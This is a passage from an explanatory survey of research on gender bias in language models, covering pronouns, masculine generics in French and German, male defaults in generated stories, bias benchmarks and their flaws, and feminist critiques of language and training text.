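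Models have also become better at understanding "they". Hartmann took 174 real uses of the word from Reddit and had 73 people and more than 40 model configurations sort them into plural, generic and specific. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time. A majority vote among 48 of the people was right 86.2% of the time, and only one person did better than the model, with 95.7% on her share of the comments. Kimi K3 did worst on specific "they", though not significantly worse than the better human annotators did on average.

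Part of the human error came from the instructions, which classed "everyone" as plural. Many people seem to have labeled it generic anyway, so Hartmann revised the categories.

These results don't show what a model writes when nobody has mentioned pronouns. Kotek and colleagues saw some neutral choices in the rewriting test described earlier, as when GPT-4o turned a first-person announcement about marrying Joselyn into a news item about a "local resident" and "their engagement". Such examples don't establish how often this happens. Some recent models still assume a man without evidence. *DAIQ* (2025), a study of what models infer about people from those people's questions, found that GPT-4.1 treated "male" as a neutral and professional fallback, while Claude Haiku 4.5 used it as a statistical baseline when there were no clues. GPT-5 made too few guesses of either gender to analyze.

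### Masculine generics in French replies

Doyen and Todirascu measured how often models write masculine generics in answers to ordinary French questions. They gave six models 10,000 questions that contained no masculine generic and 4,556 that did, having first removed questions about particular men. The models included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. A program then searched the answers for masculine nouns, using a list of 16,652 French words for people, and GPT-4o mini checked that each noun referred to a person. ("Facteur" can mean a postman or a cause.)

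On average, 27.57% of the answers to the first group contained a masculine generic, compared with 78.55% of the answers to the second. Much of that difference arises because many answers to the first group don't mention people at all. Among the answers that do, between 69% and 76% contained one. The share of each kind of word among all the nouns for people gives a fairer comparison:

| Share of nouns for people | Models, question without a masculine generic | Models, question with one | People, question without one |
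| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masculine generics | 54–59% | 77–80% | 61–65% |
| Neutral nouns, such as "personne" | 15–18% | 5–9% | 15–19% |
| Inclusive forms, such as "vendeur(euse)" | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

By this measure, the models used masculine generics slightly less than the French speakers did. The human answers came from only two collections, one written by Wikipedia users, so they are a rough guide to ordinary French. Llama 3 used inclusive forms most often, but it sometimes formed them wrongly or attached them to nouns that did not refer to people. The models used new neutral pronouns such as "iel" only to explain them.

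Old books probably don't explain these figures. "Dear Sirs" is going out of use, but the masculine plural is still standard French, so a model trained only on recent text would learn it. Models also tend to keep the form used in the question, so a question about "les étudiants" will usually get an answer that uses "les étudiants".

Machine translation also defaults to the masculine. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tested translation from Basque, which has no grammatical gender. The translations reflected real differences between occupations only to a limited extent and systematically exaggerated the masculine default. The researchers attribute this to the masculine being common in the training text and serving as the generic form in grammar. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), Llama 2 and a translation model called TowerBase chose the masculine about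 85% of the time when the source gave no clue to a worker's gender. Post-training reduced this default but left most of it in place. TowerInstruct, a post-trained version of TowerBase, chose the feminine about 25% of the time.

### Whether a neutral noun stays neutral

Bartl and colleagues applied the psychologists' method to language models, to test whether a model that reads a gender-neutral noun goes on to refer to the people in gender-neutral terms. A typical English test began "The athletes were waiting on the steps. It was obvious that some of the", and the researchers compared the probabilities of "men", "women" and "people" as the next word. They repeated this with "sportsmen" and "sportswomen" in place of "athletes", and did the same for 34 sets of nouns in 44 pairs of sentences. They tested six English models, the largest of which was Qwen2.5, with 32 billion parameters.

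Qwen's predictions mostly matched the gender of the preceding text, so "people" was the most likely word after "athletes". But "men" was about three times as likely as "women". A model without a masculine default would have given the two roughly equal probabilities.

With one person instead of a group, the neutral noun had less effect. After "The athlete was waiting on the steps", "he" was the most probable pronoun, followed by "she" and then "they", which was only about 0.12 times as probable as "he". (The paper describes "he" as 88% more probable, but a ratio of 0.12 makes it more than eight times as probable.) The low probability of "they" is partly reasonable, because the narrator can apparently see the athlete, and most writers would use "he" or "she" for a specific person in view. That can't explain why "he" was more probable than "she".

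For German, the researchers tested one small model on ten professions, each in eight forms. "Männer" (men) was always much more probable than "Frauen" (women) or "Personen" (persons), even after "Tierärztinnen" (female vets). This is probably partly because the phrase "some of the men" is common in German text, so the differences between the forms are more informative than the overall level. "Frauen" and "Personen" were both more probable after every inclusive form than after the masculine generic. Among the inclusive forms, the star raised the probability of "Frauen" most, but none made "Personen" more probable than "Frauen".

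The German model did better when it wrote its own continuations. In 160 trials, inclusive nouns generally led to neutral wording, and pairs led to further pairs. Bartl and colleagues suspect that the model was often just repeating the noun it was given. Repetition may be good enough for someone using an assistant to continue a document, because a text that begins with "Akademiker\*innen" will probably keep using that form.

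German has no established equivalent of singular "they", and models do much worse with the proposed ones. In *GRUFF* (2026), a benchmark of German pronouns, models scored about 61% on average with the new pronoun "xier" and 23% with "en", though scores varied widely for both.

### The male lead

A model can also treat men as the default without using a masculine generic, by making the main character a man when the prompt doesn't specify a gender. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, tested this in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They asked 695 people which gender usually performs each of 22 roles in their country, from engineer and secretary to caring for the elderly. They then asked eight models the same questions, and prompted them for scripts, podcasts and other media about a person in each role, using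 prompts that didn't mention gender.

When asked directly, the general-purpose models gave answers that matched local people's well, with an average correlation of 0.81. The media they generated featured more men. Across the 22 roles, the average male share was 44% in the direct answers and 66% in the generated media. The biggest change was for cooks, from 16% to 79%. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the 44% figure assumes that "most often done by men" means 75% male. The generated media still skewed more male than the direct answers when the researchers scored both on the same three-point scale.

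In India, Kenya and Nigeria, the shift was small and not statistically significant when the prompts were in English. It was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba, and about twice as large in Swahili. Hausa, another Nigerian language, showed no increase. Grammar doesn't explain this pattern. Hausa has grammatical gender and distinguishes "he" from "she", while Yoruba and Swahili use one pronoun for both, which makes it easy to leave the character's gender open.

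Kazemi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce the imbalance in film and television, where about three in four characters are men. Of the eight models, only UlizaLlama3, a Kenyan model, shifted toward women when it wrote media. Its later training used conversations mostly with pregnant women and new mothers, which supports the idea that training text is responsible.

This seems to contradict *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), in which ten models made between 65% and just over 80% of the characters in their stories female. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the difference to their prompts, which specified a role, a nationality and often a local language, and to different ways of identifying a character's gender. Whatever the reason, a test in English can miss a male default that users in Delhi or Lagos will see.

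Telling the models to correct the masculine default created new problems. When instructed to include balanced representation, or not to default to a male protagonist, every model except UlizaLlama3 shifted toward women, past the local survey results. GPT-5.1's correlation with the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22 with the first instruction and −0.09 with the second. Part of that drop is the model following instructions, since an evenly mixed cast would move the correlation toward zero. An instruction to match the country's actual demographics avoided the overshoot but brought no reliable improvement. Kazemi and colleagues also question whether models should match the survey, since doing so would repeat beliefs that people in those countries may be trying to change, while an even split would impose the developer's values on them.

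## Assumptions about jobs, character and roles: how they are measured and what is found

A model that avoids "Dear Sirs" and "chairman" can still make every nurse in its stories a woman, describe a male applicant as a leader and a female one as pleasant, or criticize a husband for something it would excuse in a wife. These assumptions are harder to measure than greetings because no single word reveals them. Researchers look for them by scoring how closely a model associates certain words, by making it choose between a man and a woman, or by analyzing the letters and stories it writes. The same model can appear very biased on one measure and almost unbiased on another.

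### Word association tests

The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in 2017, works on word vectors like those that Garg and colleagues used for each decade. It needs four lists of words. To test whether men are more closely associated with careers, X could be a list of men's names, Y women's names, A career words such as "salary" and B family words such as "wedding". For each name w, a program calculates how much more similar its vector is to the career words than to the family words:

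s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The effect size then compares the two lists of names:

d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

If the men's names average 0.06, the women's names average −0.04, and the standard deviation is 0.065 (invented figures), then d is 0.10 / 0.065, or about 1.5. When the lists are the same length, d cannot go above 2.

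A high d means that the association is consistent, but it may still be tiny. If every man's name scored 0.001 and every woman's name scored exactly 0, d would reach its maximum. The result also depends on which words the researcher chose, and the vector for a word like "salary" is only indirect evidence of how a model would write a letter to an employer.

For chat assistants, researchers put the test into a prompt. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version by Bai and colleagues, in which the model labels each word on a list with one of two groups. In a test of gender and careers, the score would be

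score = share of career words given to men + share of family words given to women − 1

If a model gave 80% of the career words to men and 90% of the family words to women, it would score 0.7. A model that gave every word to men would score 0, so the score reflects only the stereotyped pattern, not a general preference for one gender. The measure's weakness is that people don't ordinarily ask an assistant to sort words like "office" and "wedding" between men and women.

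Both tests descend from the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words, on the theory that they slow down when a pairing goes against an association they hold. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Lee and Lai (2025) instead counted the tokens that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, used for each kind of pairing. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 used more tokens when the pairings went against common associations. In the race and gender tests, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens when the pairings fitted the stereotype.

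Lee and Lai link the reversal to Claude's safety mechanisms. That is plausible, but it exposes a problem with the measure. Extra tokens may mean that a pairing was difficult for the model to process or that a stereotype triggered a more cautious response, and these are nearly opposite findings.

Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning reduces the bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning* reports reductions of up to 91% in some settings. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, tested ten models and found no significant reduction, although the strongest associations they found concerned race and social class. Unlike most association tests, their study also checked whether the scores were related to behavior, and found that models with stronger associations made more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks.

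### Forced choices and completions

Another approach gives a model two versions of a sentence and records which it prefers. The measure for neutral role nouns in the previous section works this way. Two older benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, contain hundreds of such pairs, for example a sentence about a wife's duty to wash the dishes and the same sentence about a husband's. CrowS-Pairs was built for models that fill in missing words. It hides each word of a sentence s in turn and adds up how well the model predicts them:

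PLL(s) = Σ log P(wᵢ | the rest of s)

A benchmark of this kind counts a model as biased if the stereotyped version scores higher in more than half of the pairs.

Many of the pairs are flawed. Blodgett and colleagues (2021) listed 22 kinds of fault in such benchmarks. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) reviewed the gender items in both benchmarks and found several that could not measure gender bias. One compared a young grandfather with an old one, and another compared how likely women and house burglars were to have killed with their bare hands.

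They then tested whether StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs agreed about a set of BERT-type models, including some that developers had already modified to reduce bias. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.325, too weak to rule out chance. Editing and removing faulty items raised it to 0.447. StereoSet mostly concerns personality and CrowS-Pairs mostly concerns behavior, and giving them a similar mix of topics produced the largest improvement, raising the correlation to 0.667.

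So part of the disagreement was legitimate. A model may have learned to associate women with gentleness but not with washing the dishes, and a single figure for "gender bias" hides the difference. The models in this study are much older than current assistants, so the same correlations may not hold for current ones.

Pikuliak (2025), in *GenderBench*, avoided a single figure by running 14 separate tests on 12 assistants, with 60,469 prompts in all. The models came from several companies but behaved very similarly. What changed the result was the task:

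| Task | Score across the 12 models (0 is best, 1 is worst) |
| --- | --- |
| Ranking resumés without following job stereotypes | 0.00–0.04 |
| Using the same kind of words about men and women in business documents | 0.00–0.02 |
| Rejecting a stereotype when asked about it directly | 0.02–0.08 |
| Judging a couple's quarrel the same way when the genders are swapped | 0.13–0.63 |
| Inventing a character for a given job without following the stereotype | 0.57–0.84 |

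Pikuliak rescaled the rows from different units, so a score of 0.6 on one task is not exactly twice as bad as 0.3 on another. The contrast between tasks is still hard to dismiss. An assistant answers no when asked whether women are emotional, but makes the character a woman when asked to invent a nurse. A company that tested only direct questions would wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

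Measurement is particularly lacking for long texts. *Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lum and colleagues that found no significant correlation between standard bias scores and bias in realistic long writing, including bedtime stories. Pikuliak warns that journals prefer positive findings, so researchers may keep adjusting an experiment until bias appears, and the tasks on which models do well go unreported.

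### Stereotypes and true statistics

Benchmarks often fail to separate stereotypes from true statistics about groups, such as the fact that most nurses are women, and some psychologists object to this. Lee Jussim, the best known of them, has argued that many stereotypes are fairly accurate because people's beliefs about groups often agree reasonably well with measured differences. On this view, a model that associates nurses with women has learned something true, and a test that penalizes it rewards ignorance. This is a good argument against association tests, which can't distinguish a prejudice from a correct belief about who works where. It is weaker when applied to claims about character, many of which are too vague to check. In Garg and colleagues' data, word vectors also matched people's beliefs about jobs more closely than they matched actual employment.

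The usual reply is that a belief can be accurate about a group and still lead to unfair or mistaken guesses about its members. Giachino, Rondina and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models*, using ambiguous Italian sentences about a senior and a junior colleague. In one, a manager and an assistant talked on the phone because "she" was late for the morning shift, and the model had to say who was late. They chose job titles that don't change with gender in Italian, varied the order of the jobs, and collected 3,600 replies from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

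| Replies naming the senior person | Gemini, "he" | Gemini, "she" | GPT-4o mini, "he" | GPT-4o mini, "she" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager (or assistant) | 69% | 0% | 94% | 3% |
| Head teacher (or teacher) | 36% | 0% | 32% | 7% |
| Chef (or sous-chef) | 54% | 7% | 62% | 11% |

Suppose that 30% of managers and 80% of assistants are women (invented figures), and that either person is equally likely to be the late one. Then

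P(manager | "she") = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.80) ≈ 0.27

A model whose replies matched these statistics would name the manager as the woman who was late about 27% of the time, but Gemini never did. A model that always made the most likely guess would never do so either, and with these figures it would be right 73% of the time. But its mistakes would all affect female managers, because it would always take them for the assistant.

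The sentence doesn't show who was late, and the best answer is to point that out. Giachino and colleagues discouraged this by asking for a short answer, to prevent evasion. Their result therefore shows which way two small models from 2024 guessed when pushed to guess. The 3,600 replies also come from only five basic situations, each with three pairs of jobs, so the percentages could change a good deal with other sentences.

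### Ten models and a doll named Molly

Newer models err in different directions. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, tested ten models from nine companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They used 20 pairs of phrases written in the style of a young schoolchild, with spelling mistakes. One phrase in each pair was stereotypically feminine ("My favorit toy is my doll Molly!") and the other stereotypically masculine (in this example, about a Superman figure). For each phrase, they asked the model to imagine a writer and give a name, an age and a gender, and they repeated each request ten times in separate conversations.

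They counted a girl as 1, a boy as 0 and a nonbinary child as 0.5. Their inclusivity index for a phrase is the average distance between the stereotypical answer and the actual one:

I(phrase) = average of |stereotypical answer − actual answer|

The stereotypical answer for the doll is 1. If a model generated seven girls, two boys and one nonbinary child, the index would be (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 10, or 0.25. I_F is the average index over all the feminine phrases, and I_M is the average over the masculine ones.

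Qwen3.6, a Chinese model, scored 0.250 for feminine phrases and 0.000 for masculine ones. It imagined a boy for a feminine phrase about a quarter of the time but never once imagined a girl for a masculine phrase. Mistral Small 4, from France, scored 0.158 and 0.391, so it gave a girl the Superman figure much more readily than it gave a boy the doll. The two scores also reveal how many girls each model imagined overall:

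share of girls = (1 − I_F + I_M) / 2

This is 37.5% for Qwen and about 62% for Mistral, counting each nonbinary child as half a girl. Part of Qwen's result therefore comes from a general bias toward boys, like the bias toward male leads that Kazemi and colleagues found.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4-Flash leaned the same way as Qwen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaned the same way as Mistral, but the evidence was weaker. Three of the 20 pairs were controls that stated the gender outright, such as "I am a clever girl". When Bolzoni and Capraro dropped these, Mistral's result was still statistically significant, but Claude Sonnet's was not (p = 0.070). The other five models leaned neither way.

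Those five models still stereotyped. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.075 and 0.085, the lowest average of the ten, so it gave the expected gender more often than any other model. It counts as balanced because it did this at nearly the same rate for girls and boys. A model whose answers were unaffected by the dolls and split evenly would score about 0.43 on both, allowing for the control phrases, and no model came close.

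The preference for girls was more uniform in older GPT models. In 2024, Fulgu and Capraro tested three of them with the same phrases, and all three assigned masculine phrases to girls far more often than feminine phrases to boys. GPT-5.5 no longer does this, with scores of 0.098 and 0.093. Bolzoni and Capraro's results may also depend on how the request was worded, since they tested only one wording and cite research in which trivial changes to a prompt made a similar stereotype disappear.

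### Letters and workplace messages

Of the three approaches, free text is the closest to what users receive, but it is the hardest to score because someone has to decide which words or sentences count as biased.

The classic example is Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, who asked ChatGPT for reference letters a few months after its release. In their title example, Kelly and Joseph are both 22-year-old students. Kelly's letter praised her interpersonal skills and called her well liked, while Joseph's called him a natural leader. To check whether this was typical, the researchers generated 120 letters from little more than a name, age, gender and occupation. They compared vocabularies with an odds ratio:

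OR = (odds that a word in a man's letter is of a given type) / (the same odds for a woman's letter)

A score above 1 means that a type of word is more common in men's letters. Words about taking charge and achieving scored 1.18 and words about leadership 1.07, while words about warmth and cooperation scored 0.91 and words about personal life 0.84. Professional words scored 1.00.

For a larger test, they took biographies from Wikipedia, swapped the names and genders, and had ChatGPT write 6,028 letters. The men's letters contained more positive sentences and more "agentic" ones, which present a person as acting and leading. The difference in agentic sentences was overwhelmingly significant (t = 10.47), but significance grows with the number of letters. If half of the letters were about men, the difference comes to

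10.47 × √(1/3,014 + 1/3,014) ≈ 0.27

standard deviations, which is real but modest. A reader comparing two letters would often miss it, though a university comparing thousands of applicants might not. The program that sorted the sentences had also learned what "agentic" means from examples written by ChatGPT itself.

The finding seems out of date. Pikuliak's test of business documents was modeled on this study and included reference letters, and by 2025 none of his 12 models scored above 0.02. His test counts stereotyped words and doesn't classify whole sentences, so it could have missed a remaining difference in emphasis. Still, citing Kelly and Joseph to describe current assistants means relying on results from a 2023 program.

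Language models may respond differently to phrasing associated with women or men even when names have no effect. At Johns Hopkins University, Katherine Van Koevering and colleagues took requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and added phrasing more common among American women, including hedges such as "maybe" and "I think", collective wording such as "our team", and adjectives such as "lovely". Dobson (2026) reports in *When 'I think' costs you* that GPT-4, Llama, Gemma and Mistral all responded with less formal and less sophisticated writing. Phrases associated with men produced longer, more complex drafts. Adding a man's or woman's name to the request made virtually no difference.

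The models may have matched the tone of the request, much as Talkie wrote Victorian verse when a prompt looked Victorian. A man who writes "I think" would get the same plain letter, and some users presumably want a reply in their own style. This defense is fair for a birthday message but poor for a job application, which an employer will read and whose applicant cannot know that "maybe" made the draft worse. Dobson gives no figures for the size of the effect, so it is hard to judge how much an applicant would lose. The experiment does show that a test swapping only "John" and "Jane" can miss a disadvantage that falls mainly on women.

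### Bedtime stories and talking animals

Muthukumarana and colleagues carried out one of the largest studies of free text. They asked 16 models for bedtime stories of 100 to 200 words, varying whether the child was a son or a daughter, who was telling the story and which of 35 countries the family came from. After discarding refusals and failures, they searched the remaining 62,873 stories and counted words from psychologists' dictionaries of agency (acting and achieving) and communion (caring and belonging).

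Stories for sons contained 34.88 agency words per thousand, compared with 32.14 in stories for daughters, a difference of 8.5% after adjustment. In stories for sons, communion words were also 6.7% less common, and words for assertiveness were 18.9% more common. The balance of agency and communion differed in the same direction in all 15 models with enough stories to analyze, though the difference in the smallest Mistral model could have been due to chance.

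The study is large enough to make the pattern certain, but the gap in agency is small, at about 0.4 of a word in a 150-word story. No parent would notice it, and a child who heard one such story every night would hear about three extra agency words a week.

It is also unclear whether the extra words change the plot. Three people read 50 matched pairs of stories and compared the characters' assertiveness, warmth and other qualities. The readers largely agreed, but the word counts matched their judgments only for warmth (a correlation of 0.67). The correlation was 0.25 for agency, which could be chance, and 0.04 for ability. The boys' stories may therefore include more words such as "strong" without giving the hero any more to do. Using a model as the reader doesn't yet solve this, because GPT-6 Astra agreed only weakly with the human readers.

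The researchers also found that they could easily detect from a small Llama model's internal numbers whether the request mentioned a son or a daughter. But when they replaced those numbers with the ones from the opposite request, the vocabulary of the stories changed no more than it did after a random change. So even when researchers can read the child's gender from a model's internal numbers, those particular numbers may not be what shapes the story.

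Animal stories produced a far larger skew. *'Virtually Absent'* (Nield, 2026) describes a University of Washington study in which Imani Finkley and colleagues had six models continue short stories about a talking bear, mouse or other animal of unstated gender. Of 23,800 replies, 41% made the animal male, 2% female, and 57% avoided gender, for example by repeating "the bird". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest share of female animals, at 4%.

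Male animals also outnumber female ones in popular children's books, by about two to one. Females make up roughly one in three of the gendered animals in those books, compared with one in twenty in the models' stories. Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suspects that AI companies use neutral wording to avoid bias in ambiguous cases. This wording may have replaced many of the female animals while leaving most of the males.

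### Findings that favor women

In stories about people, by contrast, models often write a disproportionate number of female characters. Pikuliak's 12 models did so, as did the models in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*. Pikuliak's models also tended to take the woman's side in couples' quarrels and gave women a slight advantage in decisions such as hiring. Stereotyping persisted despite the additional women, since male characters still appeared mostly in traditionally male jobs or with traditionally male traits.

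In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence that models judge men more harshly. They wrote 1,298 scenarios in which the user confesses to bad behavior and asks whether it was reasonable. In one, a user who keeps bees with a partner has spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else. Each scenario had two versions, one opening "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". Gemini 3 Pro scored the replies of ten models for blame, sympathy and punishing language.

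In conflicts between partners, every model was harsher on men. GPT-5.4 put the full blame on the user in 90.2% of the replies to men and 67.9% of the replies to women. Averaged over the ten models, the gap was 23 percentage points, and women received more sympathy and more explanation of their behavior. Gemini was the judge, but GPT-5.4 also scored the replies, and its scores matched Gemini's in direction for 97.5% of the comparisons, so the finding doesn't depend on using Gemini.

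These scenarios changed the partner's gender along with the user's, so the wrongdoer and the victim were always of opposite genders, and the models could have been responding to the victim's gender. In a second set, about public and workplace disputes, only the user's gender changed, and the gap in blame fell to about 6 points. Some of that drop may reflect the different subject matter, but 6 points is the better estimate of the effect of "I am a man" alone.

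The accuracy argument doesn't fully justify the larger gap. Men's violence against their partners causes more serious injury on average, so greater alarm about a man may be reasonable, but that doesn't justify blaming him more for listening to his girlfriend's voice recordings. If injuries explained the whole gap, it would be widest for violence and disappear in scenarios without it. Punishing language did differ most in the scenarios involving minor violence, but the gap in full blame was smallest there, at 19 points, compared with 21 for financial control and 26 for invasions of privacy.

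Bolzoni and Capraro found an even starker asymmetry in some models. They asked models whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture a man, or a woman, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). GPT-5.5 averaged 6.10 for abusing a man and 1.04 for abusing a woman. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 7.00 for torturing a man or a woman but 1.48 for abusing a woman. Claude Fable 5 stayed nearer the middle of the scale, with 5.06 for abusing a man and 4.79 for abusing a woman. Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always answered 1, and DeepSeek always answered 7.

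Qwen3.6 is hard to classify as "pro-male" or "pro-female". Its output never paired a girl with a masculine toy, yet it rated abusing a man at 7.00 and abusing a woman at 1.00.

### Post-training and the old-text explanation

Many researchers attribute the findings that favor women to post-training. Fulgu and Capraro gave this explanation for the older GPT models, and *More Women, Same Stereotypes* gives a similar one for its surplus of female characters. Pikuliak is more cautious and says it remains unclear which stage of training is responsible. He suggests that post-training could miss the problem because graders judge one reply at a time. They would have no reason to object to a single story about a woman engineer, and would have to see a thousand stories together to notice that 800 of the leads were women.

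Si and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons between a model before post-training and a later assistant version, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In conflicts between partners, the earlier version put the full blame on 19.3% of the men and 11.8% of the women, a gap of 7.5 points. The assistant put the full blame on 48.9% of the men and 23.3% of the women, a gap of 25.6 points.

This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Some gap already existed after pretraining. Post-training also made the model more likely to blame anyone, which widens a gap in percentage points even if the ratio stays the same. The ratio rose only from about 1.6 to 2.1. In public disputes, the gap in blame grew slightly, from 9.9 to 12.9 points, while the gap in punishing language shrank. An even smaller Qwen assistant showed a gap of only 3.3 points between partners, so post-training doesn't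 always produce a large gap.

This evidence counts against the idea that models simply mirror old text. If they did, they would be expected to produce more male characters and prefer men in hiring. Models trained on much of the same text would also be expected to lean the same way, but Qwen and Mistral lean in opposite directions over a doll. Mirroring present-day text would not explain the results either, because one in three animals is female in that text but only one in twenty is in the output. Something after pretraining, or in the wording of the request, must be changing the output.

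Old text could still account for more than these reversals suggest. The belief that certain jobs and traits belong to women appears in nearly every test, including those in which women outnumber men, and the models tuned on novels from different decades made most nurses female whatever the decade. Protecting women is also an old norm. Bolzoni and Capraro cite experiments in which people were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman, and they suggest that models may be amplifying an intuition from their training text. A gentleman of 1911 would probably have agreed that striking a woman was worse than striking a man, without considering himself a feminist. A reply that treats women more gently may therefore come from a 2026 safety policy, an Edwardian idea of chivalry or both.

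Nearly all of these tests divide people into men and women, a choice that feminist critics dispute. Few of them compare a model before and after post-training. The animal stories would be a good place to start such comparisons because one of the six models was Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from several stages of training. Anyone with the prompts could run them on each version to find out at which stage female animals disappear from the stories.

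## What feminist critics say is wrong

Suppose a patient asks an AI assistant to write to his knee surgeon, whose name he doesn't know. The letter opens "Dear Sir", but the surgeon is a woman. In America, "Dear Doctor" would have avoided the problem. In Britain it might not, because surgeons there traditionally go by "Mr", "Miss", "Mrs" or "Ms".

A tester would record a wrong greeting as one error, but feminist critics object to it for several reasons, which point to different remedies. Some blame the English language, some the training text, and others the people who decide what to measure or the assumption that every reader is either a "Sir" or a "Madam".

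### A language made by men

In *Language and woman's place*, a 1973 article that became a book in 1975, the linguist Robin Lakoff treated everyday English as evidence of how people regard women. She compared pairs of expressions that ought to differ only in gender. "He's a professional" suggested a doctor or a lawyer, but she thought most speakers would take "She's a professional" to mean a prostitute. People say "Mary is John's widow", but not "John is Mary's widower". Lakoff concluded that English speakers identify men by what they do and women by the men they are attached to.

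She explained titles in the same way. People learn from a title how to treat the person who has it. They judged a woman's standing, but not a man's, by marriage, so they wanted only women's titles to show whether the person was married.

On this account, "Dear Sir" is a symptom of unequal employment. People wrote it to surgeons because surgeons were men, and it will fade as more women become surgeons. Lakoff compared reformers who attack the words themselves to a doctor who treats measles by bleaching the red spots. Removing "Dear Sir" from a model's output would similarly treat only the symptom, since hospitals would employ no more women than before.

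Lakoff relied mostly on her own speech and that of her acquaintances. The word vectors of Garg and colleagues have since supported her broader claim that usage follows women's position in society. Her predictions were less accurate. She expected "Ms" to fail until marriage affected a woman's standing no more than a man's, and she thought it futile to try to change generic "he" because speakers don't choose pronouns consciously. But the linguist James McCawley, reviewing her book *Language and Woman's Place* in *Reason*, already described "Ms." as widely adopted, and singular "they" has since become the usual replacement for generic "he". Lakoff could reply that women's position was also changing, but the new words spread before that change was complete.

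Her article also describes a trap for women, who learn as girls to hedge and to use words like "lovely" and "divine", and are later dismissed for sounding uncertain and trivial. The Johns Hopkins experiment described earlier, in which "maybe" and "lovely" in a request led models to write plainer drafts, looks like an automated version of this trap.

Dale Spender made a much stronger claim in *Man Made Language* (1980), arguing that people notice and think about the world through the categories of their language. She said that whoever sets those categories can set them to their own advantage, and that historically men did. Her best evidence came from grammarians. In 1553 a Mr Wilson insisted that it was more natural to put the man before the woman, as in "husband and wife", and a later authority justified the order by calling the male gender "worthier". "Dear Sir or Madam" still follows Wilson's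 rule. Spender admitted that her evidence about the meanings of words was only circumstantial.

Spender would object to calling the greeting in the surgeon's letter a harmless leftover. Men devised such greetings for writing to other men, in professions that kept women out, so this one excludes her just as they have always excluded women. A model that learns from those men's letters spreads their point of view to people who never chose it, including women who ask it to write for them.

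The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Philosophy of Language* (2004, revised 2025) sets out the main objections to the claim that language as a whole is male. Words such as "piano" and "isotope" have no plausible male bias. Men controlled dictionaries, usage guides and laws, but this did not give them anything close to control over how people speak. And if men's language determined everyone's thoughts, feminists could not have noticed and described its faults.

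A narrower version of Spender's argument still holds. Before feminists coined the term "sexual harassment" in the 1970s, women found it harder to explain what was happening to them at work. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice, a gap in the shared vocabulary that hurts a disadvantaged group more than others. Talkie's training text ends more than forty years before the term appeared, so if a secretary described being harassed by her boss, Talkie might respond with advice on manners.

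The objection about control is also weaker for language models than for language in general. A developer can do a good deal to change how its model greets surgeons, whereas nobody can dictate how English speakers greet them. Spender's account of a few people shaping everyone's language arguably fits an AI company better than Mr Wilson.

Marilyn Frye, another philosopher the encyclopedia discusses, complained in 1983 that English makes writers state a person's sex even when it is irrelevant. She wrote that to use a pronoun for an author in a book review, she had to know whether the author's body produced eggs or sperm. Frye thought that this constant marking keeps alive the belief that sex matters everywhere, and that male dominance depends on this belief. She would also have objected to "Dear Madam" in the letter about a knee, because the recipient's sex is irrelevant there.

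### Value lock

The second explanation is bias in the training text. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that web text gives too much weight to people who already dominate, because others drop out at every stage of its collection. OpenAI built the training text for GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Other surveys found that 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's editors were women or girls. Harassment drives some people off large sites, and the blogs where they write instead have fewer incoming links, so crawlers are less likely to find those blogs.

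Bender and colleagues conclude that misogynistic views are more common in English training text than in the population. They may be right, but the surveys they cite can't establish this, because a survey of a site's users doesn't measure the opinions in its text. A young man on Reddit, for example, can link to a page written by anyone.

Their second argument is that social movements succeed partly by changing the words people use, but a language model learns only from text up to a certain date and can continue to produce the older usage. Bender and colleagues call this risk "value-lock". Their main example is Black Lives Matter. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and revised articles about earlier cases. A model trained before those revisions would have learned the older accounts.

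"Dear Sirs" is a smaller example. A model whose training text ended in the summer of 2025 could not have learned that the Law Society of England and Wales advised against the greeting that October. The same would apply if a hospital changed its advice on writing to surgeons. People also copy letters, so a model that kept writing "Dear Sir" could help keep the phrase in use after the habit that produced it had ended.

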